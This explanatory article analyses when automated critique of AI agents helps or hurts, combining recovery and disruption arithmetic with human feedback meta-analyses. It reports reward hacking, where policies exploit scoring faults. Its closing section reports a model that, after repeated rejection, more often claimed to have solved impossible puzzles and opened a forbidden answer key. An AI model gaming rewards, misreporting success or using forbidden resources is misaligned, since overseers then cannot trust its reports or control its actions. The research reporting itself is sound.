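# When Automated Critique Makes an AI Agent Worse

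## What automated critique is and how its effect is counted

Automated critique is the use of one AI system to judge another's work in order to improve it. A second model may comment on a draft, score an answer during training, or step in when a program seems to be going wrong. A model may also review and revise its own output. In software, automated critique is used partly because human reviewers are in short supply. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per proposed change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. They say a common response is to have a second model check every change.

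Automated critique can turn a failure into a success by objecting to a real fault, or a success into a failure by objecting to sound work. Comparing how often each happens shows whether critique helps overall.

### The parts, in one example

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task, usually over many steps and with tools. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report, reads the project's code, edits some files and submits a patch, which is a set of changes meant to fix the bug. During training, researchers usually call the agent the policy.

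A critic is a model or program that judges the agent's work and returns a comment, a warning or a verdict. Here, a second model might read the patch and return a warning that the patch will crash on an empty file. In a self-refinement loop, the same model that wrote the patch is asked to find and fix faults in it, once or many times.

Reward models and verifiers are two other common judges. A reward model is trained to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train an agent or to choose among its attempts. A verifier marks an output right or wrong, and can be a test suite, a proof checker or a model acting as judge. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) formally defines a reward model as a function that maps a prompt and a response to a real number, and a verifier as one that maps them to 0 or 1. Under these definitions, the verifier's label determines correctness and the reward model's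 score is only a proxy for it. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses both "reward model" and "execution-free verifier" for a model that scores a coding agent's work without running tests.

Real verifiers also make mistakes. Much of the research on coding agents relies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that check whether a patch has fixed the bug. Shen and colleagues report that a stricter set of tests rejects 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests, or 18.6%. Some of the stricter tests can also reject correct patches, because they require behaviour that isn't in the bug report.

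### Four routes from critic to agent

The most familiar way to give an agent critique is as text that it reads before revising. The coding agent finishes its patch, receives a review, and writes a new version while referring to both.

A critic can also interrupt a task in progress. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested two simple ways of doing this. In one, the system undoes the agent's latest action and lets it try again. In the other, the system leaves the action in place and warns the agent that failure looks likely. The risk specific to interruption is that it can disrupt a run that would have succeeded without help. Agents sometimes notice and fix their own errors, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a method for predicting which errors an agent will fix unaided, so that outside help goes only to the rest.

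In selection, the agent makes several complete attempts and a scorer picks one without changing any of them. Shum and colleagues raised one coding model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among 32 attempts. The scorer cannot break a correct patch, but it can pick an incorrect one instead. Picking at random gives, on average, the success rate of a single attempt, so selection does harm only when the scorer tends to favor incorrect patches over correct ones. This risk can grow with the number of attempts, because one incorrect patch with the top score is enough to fail the task. Reward models trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts grew.

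The fourth route is training, which adjusts the agent's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) to make outputs the critic scores highly more likely. A wrong verdict can therefore affect later tasks as well as the patch being judged. Two reward models in the SWE-RM work performed almost equally when used to select among attempts, adding 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used for training, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. Shum and colleagues explain that selection needs only the top-ranked attempt to be right, whereas training uses the score of every attempt, including near misses. A critic's performance on one route is therefore weak evidence of its value on another.

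### What the critic knows

Critics also differ in where their information comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for when a model revises its answers without external or human feedback. A coding agent does this when it revises a patch after only rereading it. If it runs the project's tests first, the critique is externally informed. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), lists other external sources, including proof assistants, search engines, human comments and stronger models.

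The word "self" doesn't reliably indicate which kind of critique is meant. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a system as self-improving even if it contains separate critics, verifiers and reward models, as long as the loop runs without ongoing human correction.

Results need particular care when the outside source of feedback is the correct answer itself. Some early experiments used the correct answer to guide revision, and the 2023 paper objected that this information is often unavailable in practice. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is right can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the experiment can't measure how often critique does that. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents that receive feedback from a simulated user, has the same limit by design because feedback starts only after a first attempt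 has failed.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the confidence in automated critique rests on the assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual argument that producing a solution requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking one does not. Anyone with a perfect checker could produce a solution by testing candidates one at a time, so producing is harder only because of the search. Whether such search can always be avoided is the P versus NP question, which is still open. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies the argument to training, treating the policy as the producer and the reward model as the checker. It suggests that for many practical problems the rule for scoring behaviour is simpler than the behaviour that scores best.

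Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. Commercial models show a similar gap. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but when asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. In the same experiments, when further training replaced an old fact with a new one, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. A critic with this flaw would let outdated work through.

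The assumption is weaker for tasks with many acceptable answers. A producer has to find only one of them, while a checker has to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge is no easier to trace. Many software bugs, for example, have several sound fixes and many more that are nearly sound. The argument from search also assumes a perfect checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selection with an approximate checker raises the expected quality of the output but guarantees nothing about any particular output.

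Critique does not necessarily help, even where checking work is easier than producing it. The critic must also avoid objecting to good work, and the agent must be able to use an objection to improve its work.

### Counting recoveries and disruptions

Comparing outcomes on the same tasks with and without critique shows its effect. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the running example. A coding agent built on the model GPT-5.5 wrote a patch for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It then reviewed each patch in a second pass, using written guidance on how to inspect assumptions and execution paths. The instructions prohibited it from running tests, and the benchmark scored both versions afterwards.

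| | Passes after review | Fails after review |
|---|---|---|
| **First patch passes** | 405 | 2 |
| **First patch fails** | 8 | 85 |

The eight are recoveries and the two are disruptions. In one disruption, on the documentation tool Sphinx, the review removed part of the formatting code that had made the first fix work. In the other, on the algebra library SymPy, the review added a check that reads a variable before it has a value.

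Three rates describe any table of this shape. The failure rate *f* is the share of tasks the agent fails without critique. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that critique turns into successes, and the disruption rate *h* is the share of the successes that it turns into failures. Recoveries then make up *f·r* of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − *f*)·*h*, so

change in success rate = *f·r* − (1 − *f*)·*h*.

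This is positive only when *f* is greater than *h*/(*r* + *h*). Vasudev and colleagues, who ran the same agents with and without a critic, state the identity and the threshold in this form with different letters. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) gives an earlier version, which splits self-correction into how often a model keeps its right answers (1 − *h*) and how often it repairs its wrong ones (*r*).

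For example, suppose critique rescues a quarter of failures and spoils a fifth of successes, so that *r* = 0.25 and *h* = 0.20. The threshold failure rate is then 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks gains 10 percentage points from recoveries and loses 12 to disruptions, for a net loss of 2. At the same rates of rescue and disruption, an agent that fails 60% of its tasks gains 15 points and loses 8, for a net gain of 7.

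The formula also limits how much critique can help. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks, critique can raise its success rate by at most 5 percentage points, but could lower it by as much as 95. So a critic that helps one agent may hurt a better one, even if both rates stay the same. The better agent's remaining failures are also likely to be harder, which would lower *r* and make the problem worse.

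For the 500 coding tasks, *f* is 18.6%, *r* is 8.6% and *h* is about 0.5%. The threshold is about 5%, well below the agent's failure rate, and the net effect is a gain of 1.2 points. The gain is mostly due to the low disruption rate, because review recovered fewer than one failure in ten. The evidence for a gain is thin. There were eight recoveries and two disruptions, and if both were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in nine. The table also leaves out anything the tests do not cover. Review changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both times. For three of these, Zhai and colleagues have an added test that the first patch fails and the revised one passes.

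Chance is a larger problem when an experiment runs the agent from scratch in each condition. In *WatchPoint*, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model, before any feedback had reached it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding-agent set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs of the same set-up. A critic that did nothing would therefore still show recoveries and disruptions, in equal numbers on average. Both rates would look substantial, and the threshold computed from them would equal the agent's own failure rate. Reviewing a fixed first patch, as in the 500-task case, avoids most of this problem, because a patch that the review doesn't change keeps its result.

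### Critics that flag only some outputs

Many systems ask for a revision only when the critic flags something. Two more rates then matter: the true-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the critic flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs it flags. If unflagged work goes through untouched,

change in success rate = *f* · (true-alarm rate) · *r* − (1 − *f*) · (false-alarm rate) · *h*,

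where *r* and *h* now count only flagged outputs. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, derive this form in a study of models revising their own answers. A critic that flags everything has both alarm rates equal to 1, which gives back the first identity.

In another illustrative example, an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and revision fixes half of the wrong outputs it touches and breaks half of the right ones. Revising every output gains 10 points and loses 40, so the success rate falls by 30 points. If the agent revises only what a critic flags, and the critic catches 80% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 10% on right outputs, the success rate rises by 4 points. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, it falls by 4 points, even though the critic catches just as many errors. The break-even rate is 20%. Because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, a one-point increase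 in the false-alarm rate lowers the success rate as much as a four-point increase in the share of errors caught raises it.

When *r* and *h* are equal, as here, critique helps exactly when the critic's verdicts are correct more often than the agent's outputs are. The agent is right 80% of the time. The critic with 10% false alarms judges 88% of outputs correctly, so it helps, while the one with 30% judges 72% correctly, so it hurts. This is the sense in which checking has to be easier than producing. If revision is more likely to break a right output than to repair a wrong one, even a critic that is correct more often than the agent can make results worse.

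Measured alarm rates fall on both sides of the break-even line. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes an automated review gate, had three models review 90 patches that had passed all of the benchmark's own tests, although 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, at high effort, rejected 55% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, at medium effort, rejected 36% and 20%, counting unusable verdicts as rejections. With the same invented values as before (a 20% failure rate, half of flagged errors fixed and half of flagged successes broken), Opus would raise the success rate by about 3 percentage points and Haiku would lower it by about 4. The rejection rates for wrong patches may understate how well both models catch errors, because for 32 of the 55 the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

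Both identities give the sign and size of an effect but not its cause. A task can enter the recovery column because the critic found the fault or because a second attempt happened to go better. Scoring can also be the cause. Chen and colleagues found that many apparent gains from self-revision arose because the grading program could read the revised answers but not the originals. In the 500-task comparison, only the reviewed patches received extra computation, and no control group got a second look without the written guidance. The six additional passes could therefore have come from the guidance or from the second look alone.

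## Experiments on people: how often feedback lowers performance

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists commonly believed that telling people how they had done nearly always improved their performance. *Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) traces this belief mainly to two psychologists. Edward Thorndike's law of effect implied that both good and bad news should help, because good news acts as a reward that strengthens correct behaviour and bad news acts as a punishment that weakens incorrect behaviour. In 1956, Ammons published an influential review of fifty years of research, but it left out much of the evidence against its conclusions. For example, the review noted that a mechanical device that showed students at once whether their exam answers were right usually improved learning, but it omitted the same researcher's finding that the device made students worse at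 learning Russian vocabulary.

### The 1996 meta-analysis

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, collected the evidence again and counted how often feedback lowered performance. Their meta-analysis converted the results of many experiments to a common scale and analysed them together. It covered feedback interventions, meaning information about a person's task performance that an outside agent deliberately provides. An archer receives one when a coach reads out the score, but not when the archer sees the arrow miss.

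Kluger and DeNisi screened about 3,000 papers and kept 131. Each had to include a control group that received no feedback, and this requirement ruled out most of the literature. Without such a group, a study can show that people improved after feedback, or that one kind of feedback worked better than another, but not that feedback was better than none, because people usually improve with practice anyway.

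The 131 papers contained 607 comparisons between a group with feedback and a group without, covering 12,652 participants. For each comparison, Kluger and DeNisi calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means in standard deviations. The average was 0.41 in favour of feedback. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with feedback does better than about 66% of people without it.

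However, the group with feedback did worse in 38% of the comparisons. Some of these comparisons came from one author's experiments on learned helplessness. Researchers in that field typically give people unsolvable problems, tell them they have failed and then watch how they cope with later tasks. There is a good case for leaving those experiments out, since feedback on an unsolvable problem cannot help anyone solve it. Without them, the share is 33%.

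### What "a third" counts

People often quote this result as if it described feedback in general. Schools Week, an education newspaper, wrote that "a third of feedback can have a negative impact on progress". The third is a share of effect sizes, not of people, studies or individual comments. Each effect size compares group averages, so many people may have benefited from feedback even where their group did worse with it, and some may have been worse off where their group did better.

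The one-third figure is the share of comparisons in which the losses from feedback outweighed the gains. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, that means (1 − *f*)·*h* is larger than *f·r*. This is also different from the disruption rate *h*, which counts spoiled successes, and the figure doesn't give *h* or *r* for any of the experiments.

That set also reflects what psychologists chose to study, and some of them were studying harm, so it isn't a random sample of the feedback people receive in daily life. The comparisons are not independent, because each paper contributed between four and five on average. One author's work alone moved the negative share by five points.

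Chance could also account for some of the negative results. Feedback with no effect would still produce a negative result about half the time, and the comparisons were small, averaging about 39 observations each. But Kluger and DeNisi found that sampling error could not explain the spread of results, since it accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.97 variance in the 607 effects.

These variances give a rough estimate, which is not in their paper, of the share of effects that are truly harmful. Subtracting the sampling error leaves a variance of 0.88, or a standard deviation of about 0.94. If the true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0.41 and that standard deviation, about 33% of them are below zero.

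After further exclusions, Kluger and DeNisi found a mean of 0.38, a variance of 0.45 and an observed negative share of 32%. If sampling error still accounts for 0.09 of the variance, the same calculation puts the share of truly negative effects at about 26%. A bell curve that includes sampling error predicts 29%, so sampling error explains two or three points of the six-point gap between the observed and estimated shares. The rest arises because the effects don't quite follow a bell curve. On the same assumptions, about 17% of true effects lie below −0.2, the size researchers conventionally call small, so about a third of the harmful effects would be slighter than that.

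So a fair estimate is that a quarter to a third of the effects in these experiments were harmful. The share depends on the assumed curve and on which studies are included, but some effects are harmful under any reasonable version of the calculation.

### Which kinds of feedback did worse

Kluger and DeNisi then looked for features, called moderators, that separated helpful feedback from harmful feedback. The table gives the average effect for comparisons on either side of each moderator, after all exclusions.

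| Moderator | Average d | Average d in the contrasting group |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 (does not) |
| Feedback reports progress since the last attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 (does not) |
| Feedback is discouraging | −0.14 | 0.33 (is not) |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 (does not) |
| Task is complex | 0.03 | 0.55 (simple) |
| Feedback threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 (little threat) |
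| Feedback comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 (does not) |

The difference for computers was only marginally significant. Discouraging feedback is the only kind in the table with a negative average. But the average for complex tasks was near zero, so if effects on those tasks varied about as much as effects overall, nearly half of them would have been negative.

Under the threshold formula for critique, an agent that fails more often gains more as long as *r* and *h* stay fixed. But people gained least from feedback on complex tasks, which were the hardest for them. In their 1998 summary, Kluger and DeNisi call it ironic that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from it. This suggests that *r* and *h* can change with task difficulty, in which case rates measured on easy tasks could give the wrong threshold for hard ones.

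Both praise and discouragement did badly, even though whether the feedback reported success or failure had no robust effect. These findings are compatible because a message can report an error without discouraging anyone, and praise usually does more than report a success. Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the self and away from the task.

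A finding of no overall difference between positive and negative feedback could also hide opposite effects that cancel out. CEBMa's workplace review, *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the research literature on the effect of feedback* (2019), describes a later randomized experiment by Kluger and Van Dijk. Compared with negative feedback, positive feedback raised performance on tasks such as those requiring creativity but lowered it on tasks requiring vigilance and attention to detail.

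The table's rows compare different experiments, with different people and tasks, so adding the correct solution to a critique won't necessarily raise its effect from 0.25 to 0.43. The moderators were also correlated with one another. For instance, discouraging feedback is also likely to threaten self-esteem, so those two rows may partly describe the same experiments. Kluger and DeNisi say they have no good theory of tasks and can't explain why feedback affects tennis players differently from managers. They advise combining feedback with clear goals, and testing whether it works before relying on it.

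### Do later meta-analyses find the same share?

The largest later count, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), found a much lower figure. It combined 994 effects from 435 studies in education, and 17% were negative. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, or 0.48 after the researchers removed 35 extreme values. The most extreme, 11.98 standard deviations, was listed in an earlier meta-analysis of music as a classroom reward, and the researchers could not work out where it had come from.

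Some of the difference from 1996 is due to subject matter, since Wisniewski and colleagues included only studies in educational settings. But much of it may be due to study design. About a quarter of their effects came from studies that tested the same people before and after feedback, with no control group. The average effect was 0.63 in those studies and 0.42 in studies with a control group, which is almost the same as the 0.41 from 1996. Practice between two tests raises scores with or without feedback, so a before-and-after study can show a gain even where feedback did harm. The 17% covers both designs, so the share in the controlled studies is probably higher.

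Publication bias is another reason to think 17% is too low. The average effect was 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations, which universities accept even when the results are weak. The journal articles, but not the dissertations, also showed the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with weak results are missing. Wisniewski and colleagues infer that researchers are less likely to publish low or negative effects. That bias would lower the share of negative effects in any count that relies on journals, including the 1996 one.

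The 2020 analysis is better understood as a second count of overlapping evidence, with looser rules on study design and stricter rules on setting, than as a new test. Wisniewski and colleagues found their studies through 32 older meta-analyses, including Kluger and DeNisi's, and half of the effects date from 1985 or earlier. The analysis neither confirms nor refutes the one-third figure.

It gives clearer evidence that the content of feedback matters. Rewards and punishments that carried almost no information had an average effect of 0.24. Feedback that said whether an answer was right, or supplied the right one, averaged 0.46. Feedback that also helped learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation had the highest average, 0.99, though this is based on only 42 effects. Where researchers measured motivation instead of test scores, 21% of effects were negative, and 86% of the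 interventions that produced them were uninformative rewards or punishments.

Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a German review for teachers, summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues of computer-delivered feedback in technology-rich lessons. The average effect was 0.23 when learners were told only whether they were right, 0.36 when they were given the correct solution, and 0.69 when they were given an explanation. Each group had 7 to 14 studies, so the exact values are uncertain, but their order matches the earlier results.

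Brummer, de Boer and colleagues report an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*. That average doesn't show how often feedback lowered performance, since Kluger and DeNisi found the same average even though 38% of their effects were below zero.

CEBMa, a centre that reviews management research, also concludes that feedback at work helps on average but can have no effect or do harm. In one field experiment it cites, employees did best with detailed feedback once a month, and more frequent reports did not improve on that.

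### Randomized trials of machine-written feedback

In recent trials, a large language model (LLM) gives feedback to people. There are too few of these trials to estimate how often the feedback lowers performance.

The simplest test compares feedback with no feedback. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial by Meyer and colleagues in which 459 upper-secondary students wrote argumentative essays in English as a foreign language and then revised them. Some received comments from an LLM, while the control group received only a general instruction to revise. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, well below the averages in the older meta-analyses, though the control group's instruction may have prompted some improvement too.

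*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, because the control condition was human feedback. In the trial, 354 students in an introductory economics course each wrote and revised two essays. For one essay, a teaching assistant wrote the feedback alone. For the other, the assistant also saw an LLM's suggestions and could accept, edit or ignore them. The order of the two conditions was random.

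Students revised better when the assistant had seen the suggestions. Adjusted for the quality of the first draft, their final scores were about 5 percentage points higher, which Lu and colleagues report as an effect size of 0.50. That looks high, because final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points in both conditions, and 5 points is about 0.3 standard deviations.

The scoring also raises doubt, because an LLM graded the essays using the same rubric and procedure that had produced the suggestions. Students who followed a suggestion were therefore working towards the criteria used to grade them. Lu and colleagues had a human expert mark 60 of the essays, and the LLM agreed with 85% of the expert's judgments. This makes it unlikely that the grades are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the LLM's errors were equally common in both conditions.

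The students then took a test on the same economics, and graders marked it without knowing which feedback each student had received. Scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. The suggestions had improved the essays without measurably improving what the students knew. Lu and colleagues think one revision may offer too little practice on each idea. For AI agents, the corresponding difference is between a critic that improves the current patch and one whose verdicts improve later patches through training.

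The trial can't show what the LLM's comments would have done without a person checking them. The system also didn't save the assistants time. They wrote more feedback instead, averaging 286 words per essay compared with 157.

In a third trial, the average effect of offering LLM feedback was close to zero and may have been negative. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students training as tutors. The trainees answered questions about classroom situations, such as how to respond to a pupil's mistake. For each lesson, the system chose at random whether to offer an LLM's explanation of how to improve the answer. Everyone received ordinary corrective feedback later in the lesson. Trainees who were offered the explanation scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on the final test, with a 95% confidence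 interval from −0.17 to 0.01. This interval is compatible with a small loss, no effect or, at most, a very small average gain.

Trainees chose to receive the LLM's feedback in 568 of the 1,671 lessons where it was available. Those who received it scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than everyone else, but people who ask for feedback may do better anyway. After adjusting for this, Thomas and colleagues found significant benefits in two of the seven lessons.

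The lesson on reacting to errors shows why the comparison is hard to interpret. Trainees who weren't offered the LLM's feedback averaged 73% on the final test. Those who were offered it and used it averaged 64%, and those who were offered it but received none averaged 56%. The lowest-scoring group never saw the feedback, so the feedback can't be the main reason for the gap. A more likely explanation is that the groups differed from the start, because in some lessons every trainee was offered feedback for a period.

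Two studies of programming courses are broader but provide weaker evidence, because neither can separate the effect of the feedback from the circumstances in which students received it. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), students who received written AI feedback after a wrong submission were more likely to eventually solve the problem, while those who received a test case instead were not. In *It's Complicated* (2026), LLM feedback was associated with a better next submission in some parts of the course but had no clear link to whether students eventually solved the exercise. Measuring only the next submission would therefore have made the feedback look more useful than it was.

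Studies also haven't settled whether AI feedback is as good as human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025), a meta-analysis of 41 studies and 4,813 students, found an average difference of 0.25 in favour of AI (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). Its abstract concludes that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback, but the interval is also consistent with a slight disadvantage or a substantial advantage for AI, and the individual results varied enormously. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) cites work by Makransky and colleagues in which students did better with LLM feedback than with none, and better still with human feedback.

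All of this evidence is tied to particular models, some now very old. Thomas and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the economics trial used GPT-4o. Current models probably make fewer factual mistakes in their comments, but people might still ignore the feedback, or use it to fix an essay without learning from it.

Recipients' opinions of feedback are a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In the essay trial by Meyer and colleagues, LLM comments raised students' ratings of usefulness by 1.19 standard deviations, six times the effect on their revisions. In another trial, offering LLM feedback to tutor trainees produced no average gain, yet 312 of the 332 trainees who rated the feedback called it helpful. In 1956, Ammons mistakenly took the fact that people like to receive feedback as evidence that it improves their work.

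## Why feedback misdirects people, and how far the explanation fits machines

Kluger and DeNisi's feedback intervention theory attributes the harm feedback can do to where it directs a person's attention. The theory builds on control theory, which in psychology describes a person as working a little like a thermostat, comparing the current state with a standard and acting to close the gap.

### How feedback moves attention

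Suppose a coach tells an archer that she scored 60 when she was aiming for 80. The score affects what she does because it falls short of her goal. The theory starts from the claim that people guide their behaviour by comparing their results with a standard.

People hold many standards at once, which the theory arranges in a hierarchy. The details of the task, such as the archer's grip, are at the bottom. The task as a whole and the effort she puts into it are in the middle. The self, including her wish to be a good archer or to look like one, is at the top. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* calls these levels task learning, task motivation and meta-task processes.

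Attention is limited, so a gap influences behaviour only if the person attends to it. Attention normally rests near the middle of the hierarchy, but feedback can move it. "Your elbow drops when you release" moves the archer's attention down to a detail of the task, while "you're the weakest in the group" moves it up to herself. The theory predicts that feedback works less well the closer attention comes to the self, because thinking about oneself uses mental capacity the task needs and stirs up emotions that can interfere. An easy task leaves capacity to spare, so attention to the self may do no harm or even help. That would explain why people gained least from feedback on complex tasks.

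Once the archer notices the gap, she can change how she shoots, decide that 60 is good enough, give up on the goal, or conclude that the coach miscounted. Kluger and DeNisi expect people to change their behaviour when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they believe they can reach it. The coach presumably wants her to change how she shoots, but she may change the wrong thing.

Positive feedback also shows a gap between result and standard, with the result above the standard. In Kluger's experiments, the further a result was above the standard, the more pleasant people felt and the more their thoughts strayed from the task. A larger gap in either direction made them more aroused and more inclined to think about the task. These reactions can have opposite effects on performance, which may be why it made no consistent difference whether feedback reported success or failure.

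The evidence for the theory is indirect. The weak effects of praise and discouragement are consistent with it, but they can't show where anyone's attention went, and the 1996 paper calls the theory preliminary.

### Harms that don't depend on feelings

Much of the theory concerns motivation, but feedback can also interfere with learning even when the recipient feels nothing about it. Three harms of this kind most plausibly have counterparts in machines.

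Feedback that consists only of "right" or "wrong" can lead people to abandon a strategy that was working. A forecaster might have two rules for predicting rain, one right 80% of the time and the other 50%. If she sticks to the better rule, she is right 80% of the time. If she switches rules after every wrong forecast, she drops the better rule after one forecast in five and the worse one after one in two. She uses the better rule for only five forecasts in seven, and her accuracy falls to about 71%, even though all the feedback she received was true. Kluger and DeNisi point to a 1989 review that describes harm from feedback in judgment tasks, where people have to learn from uncertain outcomes like these.

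People can also come to depend on feedback. An archer who hears a correction after every shot may never learn to notice her own errors. She then does well in practice but badly when the coach leaves or the task changes. Kluger and DeNisi cite a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter for this effect in motor skills.

Finally, the recipient may start trying to win approval instead of trying to perform well, like a student who learns what a teacher praises and supplies it. Kluger and DeNisi warn that recipients are more likely to pursue goals the provider never intended when feedback comes without clear goals. This is one reason they advise combining feedback with goal-setting.

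### Do agents abandon sound work?

An agent that breaks a correct patch after a review has typically acted on an objection that was wrong. It resembles the forecaster who drops her better rule, but her feedback was accurate and she read too much into a single bad outcome.

Accurate feedback that says only whether an attempt succeeded seems more often useless to models than harmful. *Seq@K* (2026) compares five sequential attempts, with feedback after each failure, to five independent attempts. On two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that it had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, because the model could often work out what had gone wrong. For two other coding models, the same feedback changed the result by at most 3.3 points. On a benchmark that grades answers against a rubric, it added about one point on average across six models.

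*Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports that a bare verdict was enough for models to solve some training problems they had failed on all four earlier attempts. They might have solved some of these on a fifth attempt without the verdict, so the comparison with independent attempts is more informative. Neither result shows whether a model abandoned a sound method because it made one mistake in applying it, which would be the closest parallel to the forecaster.

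### Can a critic become a crutch?

A critic that only comments on drafts can't have this lasting effect on an agent, because the comments don't change the agent's weights. Once the critic is removed, the agent works as it did before, unless the system has stored the comments. Dependence is a risk mainly when feedback is used in training, and showing that it occurs there requires separate evidence.

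Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *SafeBranch*. They trained agents to do simulated household tasks safely, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting a peach on it. When an agent did something unsafe, they rewound the simulation to the step that caused it, gave the agent a critic's feedback and recorded the safer action it then chose. They deleted the feedback before training on that action, reasoning that the agent would otherwise learn to act safely only when the feedback was present. Agents trained with the feedback left in scored 4 to 15 points lower on a safety measure once the critic was gone.

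That is good evidence that a model can come to rely on a critic's comments. It doesn't show that the comments made any agent worse than it would have been without a critic, because both groups had one during training. With the feedback deleted, training raised the share of tasks completed safely on the main benchmark from 3% to 28%, although the share completed, safely or not, fell from 66% to 59%.

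Research on hints raises the same concern. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "hint reliance" for how strongly a correct solution depends on the hint that led to it. A hint to factor an expression leaves the factoring to the model, while a hint that supplies the factored expression does the critical step for it. Training on solutions that depend heavily on hints may teach the model to use hints instead of solving problems.

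*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) compares models trained with hints throughout and models whose hints were gradually withdrawn. Tested without hints, the first group averaged 60.8 and the second 62.6. This gap fits a small dependence on hints at least as well as it fits no dependence, because models that relied on hints would also do worse if the hints had stayed until the end of training. The paper treats the result as evidence against dependence. Deliberately misleading hints lowered scores by at most 3.9 points on a set of competition problems.

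### Working for the score

When developers train a policy on a reward model's scores, the policy can learn to exploit faults in the scoring. The outcome resembles a student working for praise, but the student began with another aim, and feedback shifted attention away from it. The policy needs no such shift, because training applies the score as its standard from the start. Clarifying the goal, the usual remedy for people, is therefore less promising here. It may remind a student what the praise was for, but giving the policy a clearer instruction doesn't change which outputs the reward model scores highly.

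### Is there a counterpart to self-esteem or mood?

Some models respond to repeated rejection with language that sounds distressed, but nobody has established that anything like a mood then lowers their performance.

If praise and insults affected models as they affect people, tone should affect how well models perform. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) put the same 50 multiple-choice questions to four models in five tones, from very rude to very polite. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged only from 80.4% to 82.6%, and two other models were close to perfect in every tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite varied most, doing worst with a neutral tone and better at both extremes. In people, by contrast, both praise and discouragement were associated with weaker effects of feedback. The study varied the tone of the question, not of a judgment of earlier work, so it only partly tests whether models respond to feedback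 as people do.

The best evidence for a counterpart in machines comes from Google's open model Gemma. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that the model's replies became more distressed as users kept rejecting its answers. When messages such as "Continue" replaced the rejections, frustration scores stayed low and flat, even on impossible puzzles. So the distressed language came mainly from the rejection rather than from being stuck.

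Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested whether rejection also changes what Gemma 3 27B does. They gave the model up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to misbehave, such as by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The model misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% of the time after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key, which the model did more often by 38 percentage points.

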